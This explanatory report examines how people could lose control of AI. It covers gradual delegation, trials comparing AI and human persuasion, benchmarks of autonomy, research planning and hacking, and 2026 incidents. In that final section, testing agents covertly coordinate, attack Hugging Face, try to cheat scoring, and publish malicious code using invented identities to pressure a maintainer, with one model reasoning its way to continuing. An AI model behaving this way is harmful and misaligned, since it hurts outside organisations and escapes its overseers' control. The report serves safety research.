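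Suppose a hospital replaces most of its planning staff with an AI that draws up slightly worse schedules at a tenth of the cost. At first the remaining staff check every schedule. Because the system makes few obvious mistakes, they check less often, and the people who know how to do the work leave. Ten years later the hospital can still switch the system off, but it would have to cancel operations until it found a replacement. The staff can no longer easily correct the system or do without it, even though nobody has taken control away from them.

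A hospital without planners could recover by hiring some from another hospital, but recovery would be much harder if nearly every hospital lacked them. Under the report's definition, control is lost only when regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. A society that had forgotten how to run its power grid or its banks without AI might meet that definition, but an inconvenient dependence on one supplier would not.

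The *International AI Safety Report* cites evidence for two parts of this process. In one clinical study, doctors became about 6% worse at detecting tumours without AI after several months of using it. In an experiment where 2,784 people labelled data with AI help, participants were less likely to correct the AI's mistakes when doing so took extra effort or when they viewed AI favourably. Both effects concern narrow tasks and fall far short of loss of control. But people would need both their skills and a willingness to check AI's work in order to take a job back from it.

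Competition could push companies to delegate more to AI than anyone wants. Carlsmith expects that as AI becomes faster and more sophisticated, companies will feel pressure to remove the people who slow it down. Keeping a person in the process may not help if that person approves whatever the system proposes.

Delegation is probably slower than an active escape, which gives people more time to change course. But people may never feel that something has gone wrong, because each decision to delegate can be sensible by itself. An AI could have authority over more capable people because an organisation had given it the job, just as an heir can run a family firm whose employees are more capable.

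Unevenness offers less protection here and may make matters worse. Morris and colleagues warn that people who see an AI do brilliantly at one task may overestimate how well it does others and trust it too much. People would be unlikely to put a system that was mediocre at everything in charge of a hospital, but they might choose one that can prove theorems, even if it is no good at running hospitals.

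## Experiments that compare AI and human persuasion

Hinton expects an AI to talk people out of switching it off. Researchers can test how persuasive AI is by randomly assigning people to talk to an AI or to a person, then comparing how far each group's opinions move.

### Early trials against ordinary people

*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 600 short online debates on questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Each of the 900 participants argued an assigned side against GPT-4 or another participant. In half the debates, the opponent received personal details about the participant, including age, education and politics.

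With these details, GPT-4 was more persuasive than human opponents who didn't have them. The odds that a participant would end up agreeing more with the other side were 81% higher. The average difference was about 0.36 points on the five-point scale. Without the details, the odds were 22% higher, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The original article also reported that GPT-4 was more persuasive with the personal details than without them. *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) withdrew that claim because of a calculation error. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance, so it is unclear how much the details helped. The human opponents were also a weak standard, since nobody paid them to be persuasive.

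Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, paid people to persuade others. They gave 888 people a ten-question quiz, with two possible answers to each question and money for right answers. Some took it alone, and the rest took it while chatting with either a person or Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The persuader argued for the right answer to some questions, chosen at random, and for the wrong answer to the rest.

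People who worked alone got 70% of the questions right. Honest advice raised this to 78% with a paid human persuader and 82% with Claude, while misleading advice lowered it to 62% with a human and 55% with Claude. Claude's honest advice therefore raised accuracy about one and a half times as much as the humans' did, and its misleading advice lowered accuracy nearly twice as much. In a follow-up with DeepSeek v3, the model was significantly more persuasive than people only when it argued for wrong answers.

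*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that earlier comparisons had mixed results, largely because the studies tested persuasion in different contexts.

### What makes a chatbot persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports much larger trials, with 76,977 British adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. The trials show what makes AI more persuasive, but not whether it is more persuasive than people, because they included no human persuaders. Participants rated their agreement with a political opinion from 0 to 100 before and after chatting with a model. The table gives the extra change in opinion, in points, associated with each difference between models or instructions.

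| Difference | Extra change in opinion |
|---|---|
| March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | 3.5 |
| Training for persuasion (openly available models) | 2.3 |
| Instructions to use facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Ten times as much computing power in initial training | 1.6 |
| Training for persuasion (leading companies' models) | 0.6 |
| Personal data about the participant | 0.4 |

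For the persuasion training, Hackenburg and colleagues trained a second model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's opinion. At each turn, the chatbot wrote at least 12 possible replies and sent the one predicted to be most persuasive. This made a small, openly available model about as persuasive as the older version of the far larger GPT-4o. A developer can therefore make a model more persuasive without making it better at everything else, and a score for general ability could badly underestimate how persuasive a model is.

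The most persuasive models and instructions were generally those that produced the most factual claims, but they also tended to produce more false ones. When the newer GPT-4o was told to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move opinions by 15.9 points, and that about 30% of its claims would be inaccurate.

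The false claims don't seem to have caused the extra persuasion. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make things up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Perhaps a model that has to produce many claims makes more mistakes. If so, developers might be able to make AI more accurate without making it less persuasive. That would be good for public debate, but it wouldn't help people resist an AI that was trying to get something from them.

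### Newer models against experts

In 2026, several of the same researchers tested newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, against much stronger human persuaders (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*). The experts could win prizes of up to £1,000. The elite debaters included four world champions, who helped to choose the issues and had about eight paid hours to research them. The table shows how far each human group moved opinions on a 100-point scale, compared with a chat about a neutral subject, and how much further the AI moved them.

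| Human persuaders | Change in opinion | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. Even so, none of the 275 people in the trials with laypeople and debaters was reliably more persuasive than the AI.

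The AI's main advantage was speed. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to roughly the debaters' speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters. The AI was therefore "better than humans at persuasion" mostly because it could put more arguments into each reply, not because its arguments were better. The rules may have exaggerated this advantage a little by barring the human persuaders from pasting in prepared text.

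Outside experiments, an AI would usually be able to use its speed, so the advantage still matters. But people who oversee an AI could reduce that advantage by accepting only short messages.

Participants were also poor at noticing falsehoods. The share of a persuader's claims that were false was almost unrelated to whether participants thought the persuader had lied.

These results are still far from the AI Hinton describes, which would win any debate. Of the people who opposed a policy at the start, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human persuader. More than half of those who talked to the AI still didn't support the policy, even though they had little at stake and no particular reason to resist.

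Comparisons with political advertising have also become more favourable to AI. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) found that Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet were about as persuasive as videos of people arguing for a policy. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found that newer models did better. Conversations with them raised support for an immigration policy by about 20 percentage points, compared with about 14 for a video. But the video lasted a minute at most and could not answer questions, so a person in a live chat might also have been more persuasive than the video.

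Chen and colleagues also found that instructions to use facts did not make every model more persuasive. The instructions reduced GPT-4.1's effect from about 17 points to 13. The 2025 finding about facts therefore seems to be a tendency with exceptions. The finding that personal data make little difference looks stronger now that Salvi and colleagues have corrected their result.

### From opinions to actions

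An AI trying to escape would need people to act, not just agree with it. In Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues' *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), AI models tried to persuade British adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament. Conversations of about seven minutes raised the share who signed by 13 percentage points in one study and 20 in another.

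Hackenburg and colleagues found that presenting facts about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions but the worst of eight strategies for getting signatures. Across models and instructions, they found no link between the effect on opinions and the effect on signing. They compared only 15 versions in the first study and eight in the second, so they could have missed a moderate link. Still, a trial that measures only opinions may be a poor guide to whether an AI can recruit helpers.

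The conversations changed opinions mostly among people who had disagreed, but they produced signatures mostly among people who already agreed. An AI that needed helpers might therefore do better by looking for sympathisers, as Cortés did, than by trying to convert opponents.

The study with expert persuaders also compared how well AI and humans could persuade people to do something. Its participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity. The canvassers increased the average donation by about 7 pence and the AI by 21 pence. The AI's effect was about three times as large, but giving away a few pence is much easier than breaking an employer's security rules.

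### Whether the influence lasts

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues asked 2,782 participants for their opinions again, five to ten months after the conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. Neither had a detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months later.

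A brief effect may be enough for an AI to get someone to reveal a password once. To keep a helper for months, it would probably have to stay in touch, and we can learn little about that from the results of one conversation. Most studies measure opinions straight after a single exchange, which is partly why *Talk2AI* (2026) collected conversations in which people discussed the same topic with an AI over four weeks.

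The closest test of lasting trust comes from research on romance scams in *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025). For a week, 22 volunteers exchanged messages with two partners, without knowing that one was an AI. They trusted the AI more and sent it most of their messages. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app, and 46% installed it when the AI asked, compared with 18% when the human asked.

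Those percentages represent only about ten and four people. The AI also recommended a productivity app, while the human recommended a puzzle game, so some volunteers may have preferred one app to the other. The study shows that an AI can keep up a friendly relationship for a week, but it is too small to show how much better AI is at this than people are.

Trust can also fall with experience. In the quiz experiment by Liu and colleagues, Claude's lead over human persuaders was about 13 percentage points on the first question and shrank by about one point with each question after that. The decline came mainly from questions on which Claude argued for the wrong answer. People who stayed confident in the right answer when Claude argued against it were less likely to follow its later advice.

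But people notice bad advice only if they have some way to check it. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, gave participants advice on five difficult questions about subjects such as physics and probability. Participants who learned the correct answer after each conversation came to follow a reliable AI 67% of the time and one that was always wrong 21% of the time. Without this feedback, participants followed the reliable AI 38% of the time and the one that was always wrong 48% of the time.

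In another experiment, participants followed AI advisers 83% of the time and human advisers 65% of the time. This suggests that a large gap in knowledge could make an AI more persuasive even if its arguments were no better. Supervisors who know less about a subject also find it harder to learn from the AI's mistakes.

### Persuading an organisation

Most of these trials put one person in a private chat with a stranger. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reports that earlier work concentrated on public policy and on people in the United States and Britain. An engineer guarding a dangerous system would be in a different position, with professional duties, a reason to be suspicious and colleagues to consult.

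AI can at least pass as a human member of a small group. In *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), Yan, Jin and colleagues placed undisclosed AI systems in online teams of three. Participants identified 32% of the AI teammates as AI but also mistook 28% of the humans for AI, so they did little better than guess. They trusted the AI teammates slightly less than the human ones, and trusted supportive AI more than AI that disagreed with the group. Yan and colleagues did not measure whether the AI changed the teams' decisions.

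How much persuasive skill matters in an organisation depends on how many people have to agree. Suppose each person decides independently, and an AI has a 48% chance of persuading each one while a human has a 34% chance, the best human group's success rate with people who opposed a policy. If three people must agree, the AI succeeds 11% of the time and the human 4%. If persuading any one of ten people is enough, both succeed at least 98% of the time. The chances would be much lower for a dangerous request, but the AI's extra skill would still matter most when several people had to approve.

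These figures could fall or rise if people consulted each other. One sceptical colleague might warn everyone else, or someone the AI had convinced might persuade the others. None of these trials tested which is more likely.

Scale can matter even if an AI is no more persuasive than a person. If one person in 1,000 would agree to a harmful request, an AI that held 10,000 conversations would find about ten helpers. A person holding 20 conversations a day would need 500 days to do the same. But if one person in 100 reported the request, the AI's conversations would also produce about 100 reports. Holding many conversations is therefore more useful when the request looks innocent.

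Low cost has a similar effect. Chen and colleagues found in 2025 that AI was no more persuasive than campaign videos, but they estimated that persuading one voter would cost $48 to $74 with AI, compared with about $100 with ordinary campaign methods. The main obstacle to using AI was getting voters to start a conversation, and ordinary campaigns could still reach many more people. A popular chatbot has much less difficulty with this because its users start conversations themselves.

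Criminals already use AI to save labour. Gressel and colleagues interviewed 145 people who had worked in romance scams. They found that in one operation of about 300 people, 87% of the staff made first contact with victims or built their trust, mostly through text messages that AI could write. The gangs left the last step, getting victims to hand over large sums, to their most experienced people. The interviews, which ended in 2025, suggest that AI could take over most of the conversations in a scam before anyone relied on it for the hardest one.

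## Tests of planning, autonomous work and hacking

Getting a password from someone is only one step in an AI's escape. The AI still has to use it, keep working without supervision and change its plan when something goes wrong. Researchers can measure these abilities more directly than persuasion, because for many programming and hacking tasks a computer can check whether the AI succeeded.

### Task length as a measure of autonomy

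METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, rates models by the length of the tasks they can complete, measured by how long the tasks would take a person. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues, 2025) defined a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task it has a 50% chance of completing. For leading models of early 2025, such as OpenAI's o3, this was about 110 minutes.

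METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the estimate.

1. Professionals in software, machine learning or security attempt each task without knowing the project beforehand. METR averages the times of those who succeed, or uses an expert's estimate if it has no reliable times.
2. The AI system attempts each task six times. Reviewers check for attempts that succeeded by cheating and correct their scores.
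3. METR fits a curve that relates the system's chance of success to the time each task takes people, and finds the length at which the chance is 50%.

The curve is

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the time the task takes a person, h is the model's 50% horizon and β is how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. METR (2026) calculates the 80% horizon from the same curve, as h × (1/4)^(1/β).

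The horizon measures how difficult tasks are by how long they take people, not by how long the AI works on them. AI agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. A 50% horizon is also an average, so an AI can succeed reliably at some tasks of that length and fail reliably at others. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, but on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. An AI that could choose its own tasks might therefore do much better than its horizon would lead us to expect.

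Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists these values from METR's data, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 4.9 hours (2.7–10.4) | 49 minutes (21–105) |
| GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 5.9 hours (3.3–13.6) | 66 minutes (32–132) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 12.0 hours (5.3–60.6) | 70 minutes (27–170) |

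Opus 4.6's 50% horizon is more than twice as long as Opus 4.5's, but its 80% horizon is only about 40% longer. The confidence intervals are too wide to tell whether reliability really improved more slowly. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short. Extrapolating the curve for Opus 4.6 that far would give a 99% horizon of about 20 seconds, which illustrates why a long 50% horizon is little help to an agent that must not make a single mistake.

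These tasks can no longer measure newer models reliably. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable, probably because only 31 of the 228 tasks take people eight hours or more (METR, 2026). An update published in November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), uses longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. If the ratio between the two horizons has stayed within the range in the table, the 80% horizon for such a model would be about four to eight hours.

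The growth rate of the time horizons is more certain than their length. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But a systematic error in those times, as large as the usual difference between people, would multiply or divide the horizons by 2.3. Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon could then be about 5 or 28 hours.

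Increasing task length by the same factor does not always reflect the same gain in ability either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI, while difficulty rises steadily with length outside that range. Progressing from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier for AI than progressing from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

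### What the time horizon leaves out

METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They are self-contained, with clear instructions and a result that a computer can check. Most jobs involve other people, unwritten knowledge and goals that a computer can't score. METR expects a model's time horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work.

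Transformer's *Against the METR graph* argues that METR should have featured more prominently its results on the messier half of its original tasks, where no model succeeded more than 30% of the time. That figure is out of date because the models tested were from early 2025 or before. But METR has also found that models score substantially lower when reviewers judge a piece of work as a whole than when automatic tests grade it.

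The November update included tasks that require judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. They have improved at designing tests, since METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", while models from a year earlier were clearly below it. The bar is presumably lower than being useful to METR's staff.

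Other organisations have found a similar gap in their own work. OpenAI reported that its models did worse on real tasks from its employees than on METR's original tasks. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI. None of them met Epoch AI's standard for employees, not even the two with the highest general capability scores.

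### Choosing experiments in TasteVal

Planning is harder to measure than programming because a good plan can fail if the agent carries it out badly. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) separated planning from execution in AI research. The tested model chose the experiments and interpreted the results, while Claude Opus 4.8 wrote and ran the code in every test.

The eight tasks covered subjects such as selecting training data, training language models and protecting models against hostile prompts. Each attempt could use one powerful AI chip for 40 hours and last 120 hours overall. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. At least two experts attempted each task with the same chip, time limits and coding model, but without AI help in designing experiments. The best expert attempt on each task became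 the baseline.

To compare a model with that attempt, Jaffe and Sherburn took the final score of whichever did worse and calculated

compute multiplier = expert's chip hours to reach that score / model's chip hours to reach it

Claude Opus 5.5 had an average multiplier of 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). At that rate, the model would take about 17 hours to match a result that took the expert 40 hours. Its attempts cost an average of $282, compared with $9,123 for the experts. Opus 5.5 refused one of the eight tasks, but leaving that task out of the whole comparison hardly changed the result.

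A model can reach a good result much sooner than an expert and then improve on it only slightly, so a multiplier of 2.3 doesn't mean that the model's research was 2.3 times as good. The multiplier of leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, while their final scores relative to the experts have doubled only about every 15 months.

The average also hides large differences between tasks. Although all eight are in AI research, Jaffe and Sherburn found that a model's multipliers often differed by orders of magnitude. They averaged the multipliers with a geometric mean, so a model that was 53 times as efficient as the expert on one task and a tenth as efficient on another would also average 2.3. Opus 5.5 is ahead of the experts on average, but it doesn't dominate them if it is behind on even one task.

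Models were worse than experts at telling real improvements from luck. The strongest experts first measured how much results varied when they repeated the same experiment, and later ignored improvements smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment. Models also didn't come up with fundamentally new methods, since none of 540 final submissions contained a component missing from the existing literature. But the experts' submissions didn't either, so this is not evidence that people were more original.

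The tasks had a clear score, which real research often lacks. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four tasks, the multiplier of Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With so few tasks, the fall could be due to chance. The experts had the scoring method, so 0.54 understates how well the model would compare with people who lacked it too.

### Keeping a plan going

Newer models are better at making progress throughout a long project. Older ones such as o1 often found a workable solution early and then only adjusted its settings. In TasteVal, 21% of GPT-5's attempts improved after the first 30 chip hours, compared with 43% of Fable 5.1's.

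Jaffe and Sherburn also tested foresight by having models predict the results of 1,173 experiments. They compared the models with a simple guess that each experiment would score the same as the last one. The best models have closed about half the gap between that guess and the most accurate prediction possible, and on the current trend would close 90% of it by about 2030. Foresight is improving much more slowly than efficiency. An agent that can easily try many ideas needs little foresight, but one whose first failure might alert its overseers would need a lot more.

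Running a business also tests whether a model can sustain a plan, but with customers and suppliers who have their own aims. In 2025, Anthropic had a Claude model run a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month. The model found suppliers and took orders, but it sold some goods below cost and let employees talk it into discounts, and the shop lost money. In a simulated vending-machine business the same year, some models misread a delivery date or forgot an order and never recovered. Much stronger models have since replaced them, so these failures are weak evidence of what AI can do now. But haggling customers are a mild form of the opposition an escaping AI would face, and neither TasteVal nor METR's original tasks include any such opposition.

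### Finding and exploiting software flaws

Breaking into a computer system usually requires finding a flaw and then working out how to use it. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. It considered the model so good at both tasks that it first gave access to selected organisations to help them secure their software. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviews the public evidence for each ability separately.

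The evidence of a jump in AI models' ability to exploit security flaws is strong. Epoch AI combined about fifteen security benchmarks, most of which test this ability, into one index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some people had seen little difference between the two models, partly because they looked at an earlier version of Mythos Preview or at benchmarks where both models scored near the maximum.

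It is less clear how much better Mythos Preview was at finding flaws. At 21 notable organisations, serious flaws on public record were 142% above their 2025 level in April 2026 and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million of free use for the search, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same funding. Mozilla rated Mythos Preview as highly as elite security researchers, although the model found no entirely new types of flaw. In curl, a heavily checked piece of software, it found one minor flaw and reported four that weren't real.

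Epoch AI takes the curl result as a sign that earlier AI tools had already found whatever Mythos Preview could find there. It may also mean that few flaws were left for anyone to find. Either way, the result suggests that defenders who keep checking their software with the best available tools can leave attackers far fewer flaws to exploit.

Mythos Preview made fewer false reports than earlier models, partly because it could test a suspected flaw by trying to exploit it. Such testing saves defenders time, but it would also let an AI check its own discoveries without a person's help.

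### Simulated attacks without defenders

A complete attack requires many such steps in the right order. The AI Security Institute, a British government body, builds imitation computer networks to test models on simulated attacks. Its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model did significantly better on these than earlier models. Mythos Preview completed one of the simulations in three of its ten attempts, while no other model in Epoch AI's comparison had completed it.

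Another simulation has 32 steps. If the steps were independent and the AI had one try at each, it would need about a 98% chance of success per step to have an even chance of finishing. The required chance per step is much lower if the AI can retry a failed step.

The simulated networks had no active defenders. A forum thread started by dgavey, *Evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, quotes the institute's warning that real security teams watch for intruders and adapt. The institute recorded the alerts that models set off but didn't penalize models for them, so an attack that set off many alerts could score as well as a stealthy one. The journalist Tom Quinn reports that the institute could not determine whether Mythos Preview could meaningfully attack well-defended systems.

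### Whether success carries over to contested plans

The evidence that AI performs near the level of top human specialists is clearest for hacking. Autonomy has grown quickly, but mostly on software tasks with clear goals. The evidence is weakest for planning, because TasteVal covers only one kind of research and the cognitive profiles of earlier models did not clearly separate planning from other abilities.

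How people judge success seems to matter more than whether a test measures planning, autonomous work or hacking. EconoTimes' *Claude Opus 5.5 Outperformed Expert Solutions* (2026) describes a test in which AI agents had up to 12 hours to improve working scientific programs.

| Task | Result | How success was judged |
|---|---|---|
| AI research in TasteVal | Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert attempts | Automatic score |
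| Improving scientific programs | Opus 5.5 beat the expert solution on 86 of 100 | Hidden tests |
| Real work tasks from Epoch AI | None of six models was good enough | Epoch AI's standard for employees |
| Designing tests of AI | None of the AI designs was useful | METR staff's opinion |

The scoring may partly explain the contrast. In TASTE, an Anthropic benchmark unrelated to TasteVal, the right answer to each question is the research proposal that experienced AI safety researchers preferred. A model with better judgement than the researchers would lose marks whenever it disagreed with them, so such a test can't show AI outperforming people by much. Scoring doesn't explain all of the contrast, since METR's staff would presumably have welcomed a useful design from any source.

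An escape would include both kinds of task. An AI that breaks into a computer learns immediately whether it has succeeded, much as it does in a benchmark, so its skill at such steps probably carries over fairly well. But it may get no sign that a security team has noticed and is watching. It would then have to decide whether to continue, wait or give up, which depends on judgement and on predicting what people will do. The tests give much less reason to think that AI exceeds experts at either of these.

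This may not protect people for long. If withholding the score halves a model's research efficiency, as it seemed to in TasteVal, three more months of progress at the recent rate would make up the loss. Nobody has measured how much an active opponent would reduce an AI's success. A security team could use newer models too. A more informative test would put an AI agent against a team with its own AI tools and end the attempt as soon as the team caught the agent.

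## Incidents in which AI agents acted beyond their instructions

Loss of control depends on what AI does without being asked, as well as on the abilities that benchmarks measure. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) reviewed 19 studies relevant to this unprompted behavior.

### How strong the experimental evidence is

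Uuk and colleagues took eight properties from published scenarios of how people might lose control of AI. Three of the researchers then rated each study separately on three questions, and the majority decided each rating.

- Construct validity: does the study really measure the property, or something else, such as memorised answers?
- Content validity: does it cover the whole property?
- External validity: would the result hold outside the experiment?

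Each rating was "reasonable", "caution" or "insufficient". A single "insufficient" made a study's evidence "speculative". Otherwise, at least two "reasonable" ratings made a property "highly plausible" if the study supported it, or "highly implausible" if the study found evidence against it. With fewer than two, the study's evidence counted as weak. Some studies appear in more than one row of the table.

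| Property | Studies for | Studies against | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic deception | 6 | 1 | Weakly plausible |
| Situational awareness (knowing what it is and where it is running) | 3 | 3 | Weakly implausible |
| Agency (pursuing goals independently) | 3 | 0 | Weakly plausible |
| Persuasion | 2 | 0 | Weakly plausible |
| Reward hacking (scoring well in ways the developers did not intend) | 2 | 0 | Weakly plausible |
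| Self-preservation | 2 | 0 | Weakly plausible |
| Autonomous replication (copying itself without help) | 1 | 1 | Speculative |
| Goal misgeneralisation (learning a goal that fits training but not later use) | 1 | 0 | Weakly plausible |

Uuk and colleagues conclude that loss of control is "weakly plausible". This term describes the evidence, which points towards the risk but has serious flaws, rather than the probability of losing control.

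The studies' main weakness is external validity, on which none was rated above "caution". Many of the experiments put AI in invented crises or gave it strong hints about what to do. A study could therefore reach the higher grade only if it was rated "reasonable" on both other questions. Only one was, and it found evidence against situational awareness. The verdict thus depends more on how realistic the experiments were than on what they found. It also depends on the raters, since stricter ones would have called six of the eight properties speculative, and more generous ones would have called agency and strategic deception highly plausible.

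The review covers AI systems only up to mid-2025. Its evidence on persuasion includes the debates with GPT-4 but none of the later trials against experts.

Uuk and colleagues point out that better experiments may be impossible for the most dangerous properties, because no responsible researcher would let an AI spread across the internet to see whether it could. In 2026, several organisations discovered that their agents had been acting on the real internet without permission.

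### Three organisations' incidents

The best-documented cases became public in July 2026. All of them happened during tests of hacking ability, in which an agent must break into a target and retrieve a hidden piece of text called a flag. The testers had switched off some of the usual safeguards, so these cases are a poor guide to ordinary use. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that its models were over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure in such a test when they ran with ChatGPT's normal software and instructions.

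OpenAI's case was the largest. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes how about 1,200 agents that should have worked separately found a way to leave one another messages. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts AI models and data. Most ran on an internal research model, and about 5% of the activity came from GPT-5.6 Sol.

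OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models broke into the systems of three outside organisations. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. Unlike OpenAI's models, they therefore reached the internet without breaking out of their test environment.

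The AI Security Institute (AISI) had deliberately turned on internet access. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It used several invented identities to press the project's maintainer, who approves changes, to accept the code. Nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs included unsanctioned actions, compared with one of GPT-5.6 Sol's 35.

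### Expert hacking and simple persistence

OpenAI's agents hacked at an expert level. They found several previously unknown software flaws and combined them to gain administrator-level access to parts of OpenAI's and Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face had a security team, so the incident provides some evidence of how agents perform against active defenders, which the simulated attacks didn't include. However, one successful break-in isn't enough to estimate how often agents would succeed against other companies.

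Wijk and colleagues think the group of agents achieved things that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have, even with much more time. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to run experiments for the others. But the agents also hindered one another. Wijk and colleagues relied on AI to read most of the records, which may have made the teamwork look more impressive than it was.

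Claude needed much less skill. Anthropic reports that it got in with basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords. Its persistence stood out. In one case, Mythos 5 needed an account to publish malicious code in a public software library, and it tried one method after another until it got one. Fifteen real systems then ran the code, and Mythos 5 used what it obtained from one of them to enter a security company's database.

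An AI can therefore cause a serious breach with ordinary hacking skills if it keeps trying and some of its targets are badly protected.

### Misjudging the task and the surroundings

The agents' judgement was far worse than their hacking. Within hours, OpenAI's agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task, and could have submitted it for full marks. But they had read a research paper about the test and wrongly concluded that OpenAI would check how they had obtained the flag. OpenAI (2026) at first reported that they had attacked Hugging Face to get the answers, but Wijk and colleagues found that most did so to learn how the scoring worked so that they could cheat it. Days of hacking did not raise their scores.

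The agents were also bad at giving up. OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed were among 198 that none of its models had ever solved. Some of the test's tasks are impossible, and a sensible employee would have reported the problem instead of continuing to try.

The agents also swayed one another easily. One agent paused because it recognised that running code on Hugging Face's system was unauthorised. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first took this as permission. A few agents refused to take part and called the attack unethical, but more than 90% of those active on the message board at the time joined in.

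Early in its run, Claude Mythos 5 noted that publishing the code would be "NOT okay" on the real internet. It then wrongly decided that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers' clocks showed the year 2026. In July, Anthropic treated this as an understandable error and considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the model's values.

After further experiments, Anthropic withdrew that interpretation. When it showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the same evidence without the earlier history, they were much more likely to recognise that the system was real. When Anthropic edited the record to make the simulation less believable, Mythos 5 acknowledged more possible harm but mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Mythos 5 could probably tell that the internet was real, but its reasoning favoured whatever conclusion let it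 continue.

The other two models in Anthropic's July report behaved differently. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. An internal research model stopped once it realised its target was real. That may have been luck, since it usually continued when Anthropic reran the test from earlier points.

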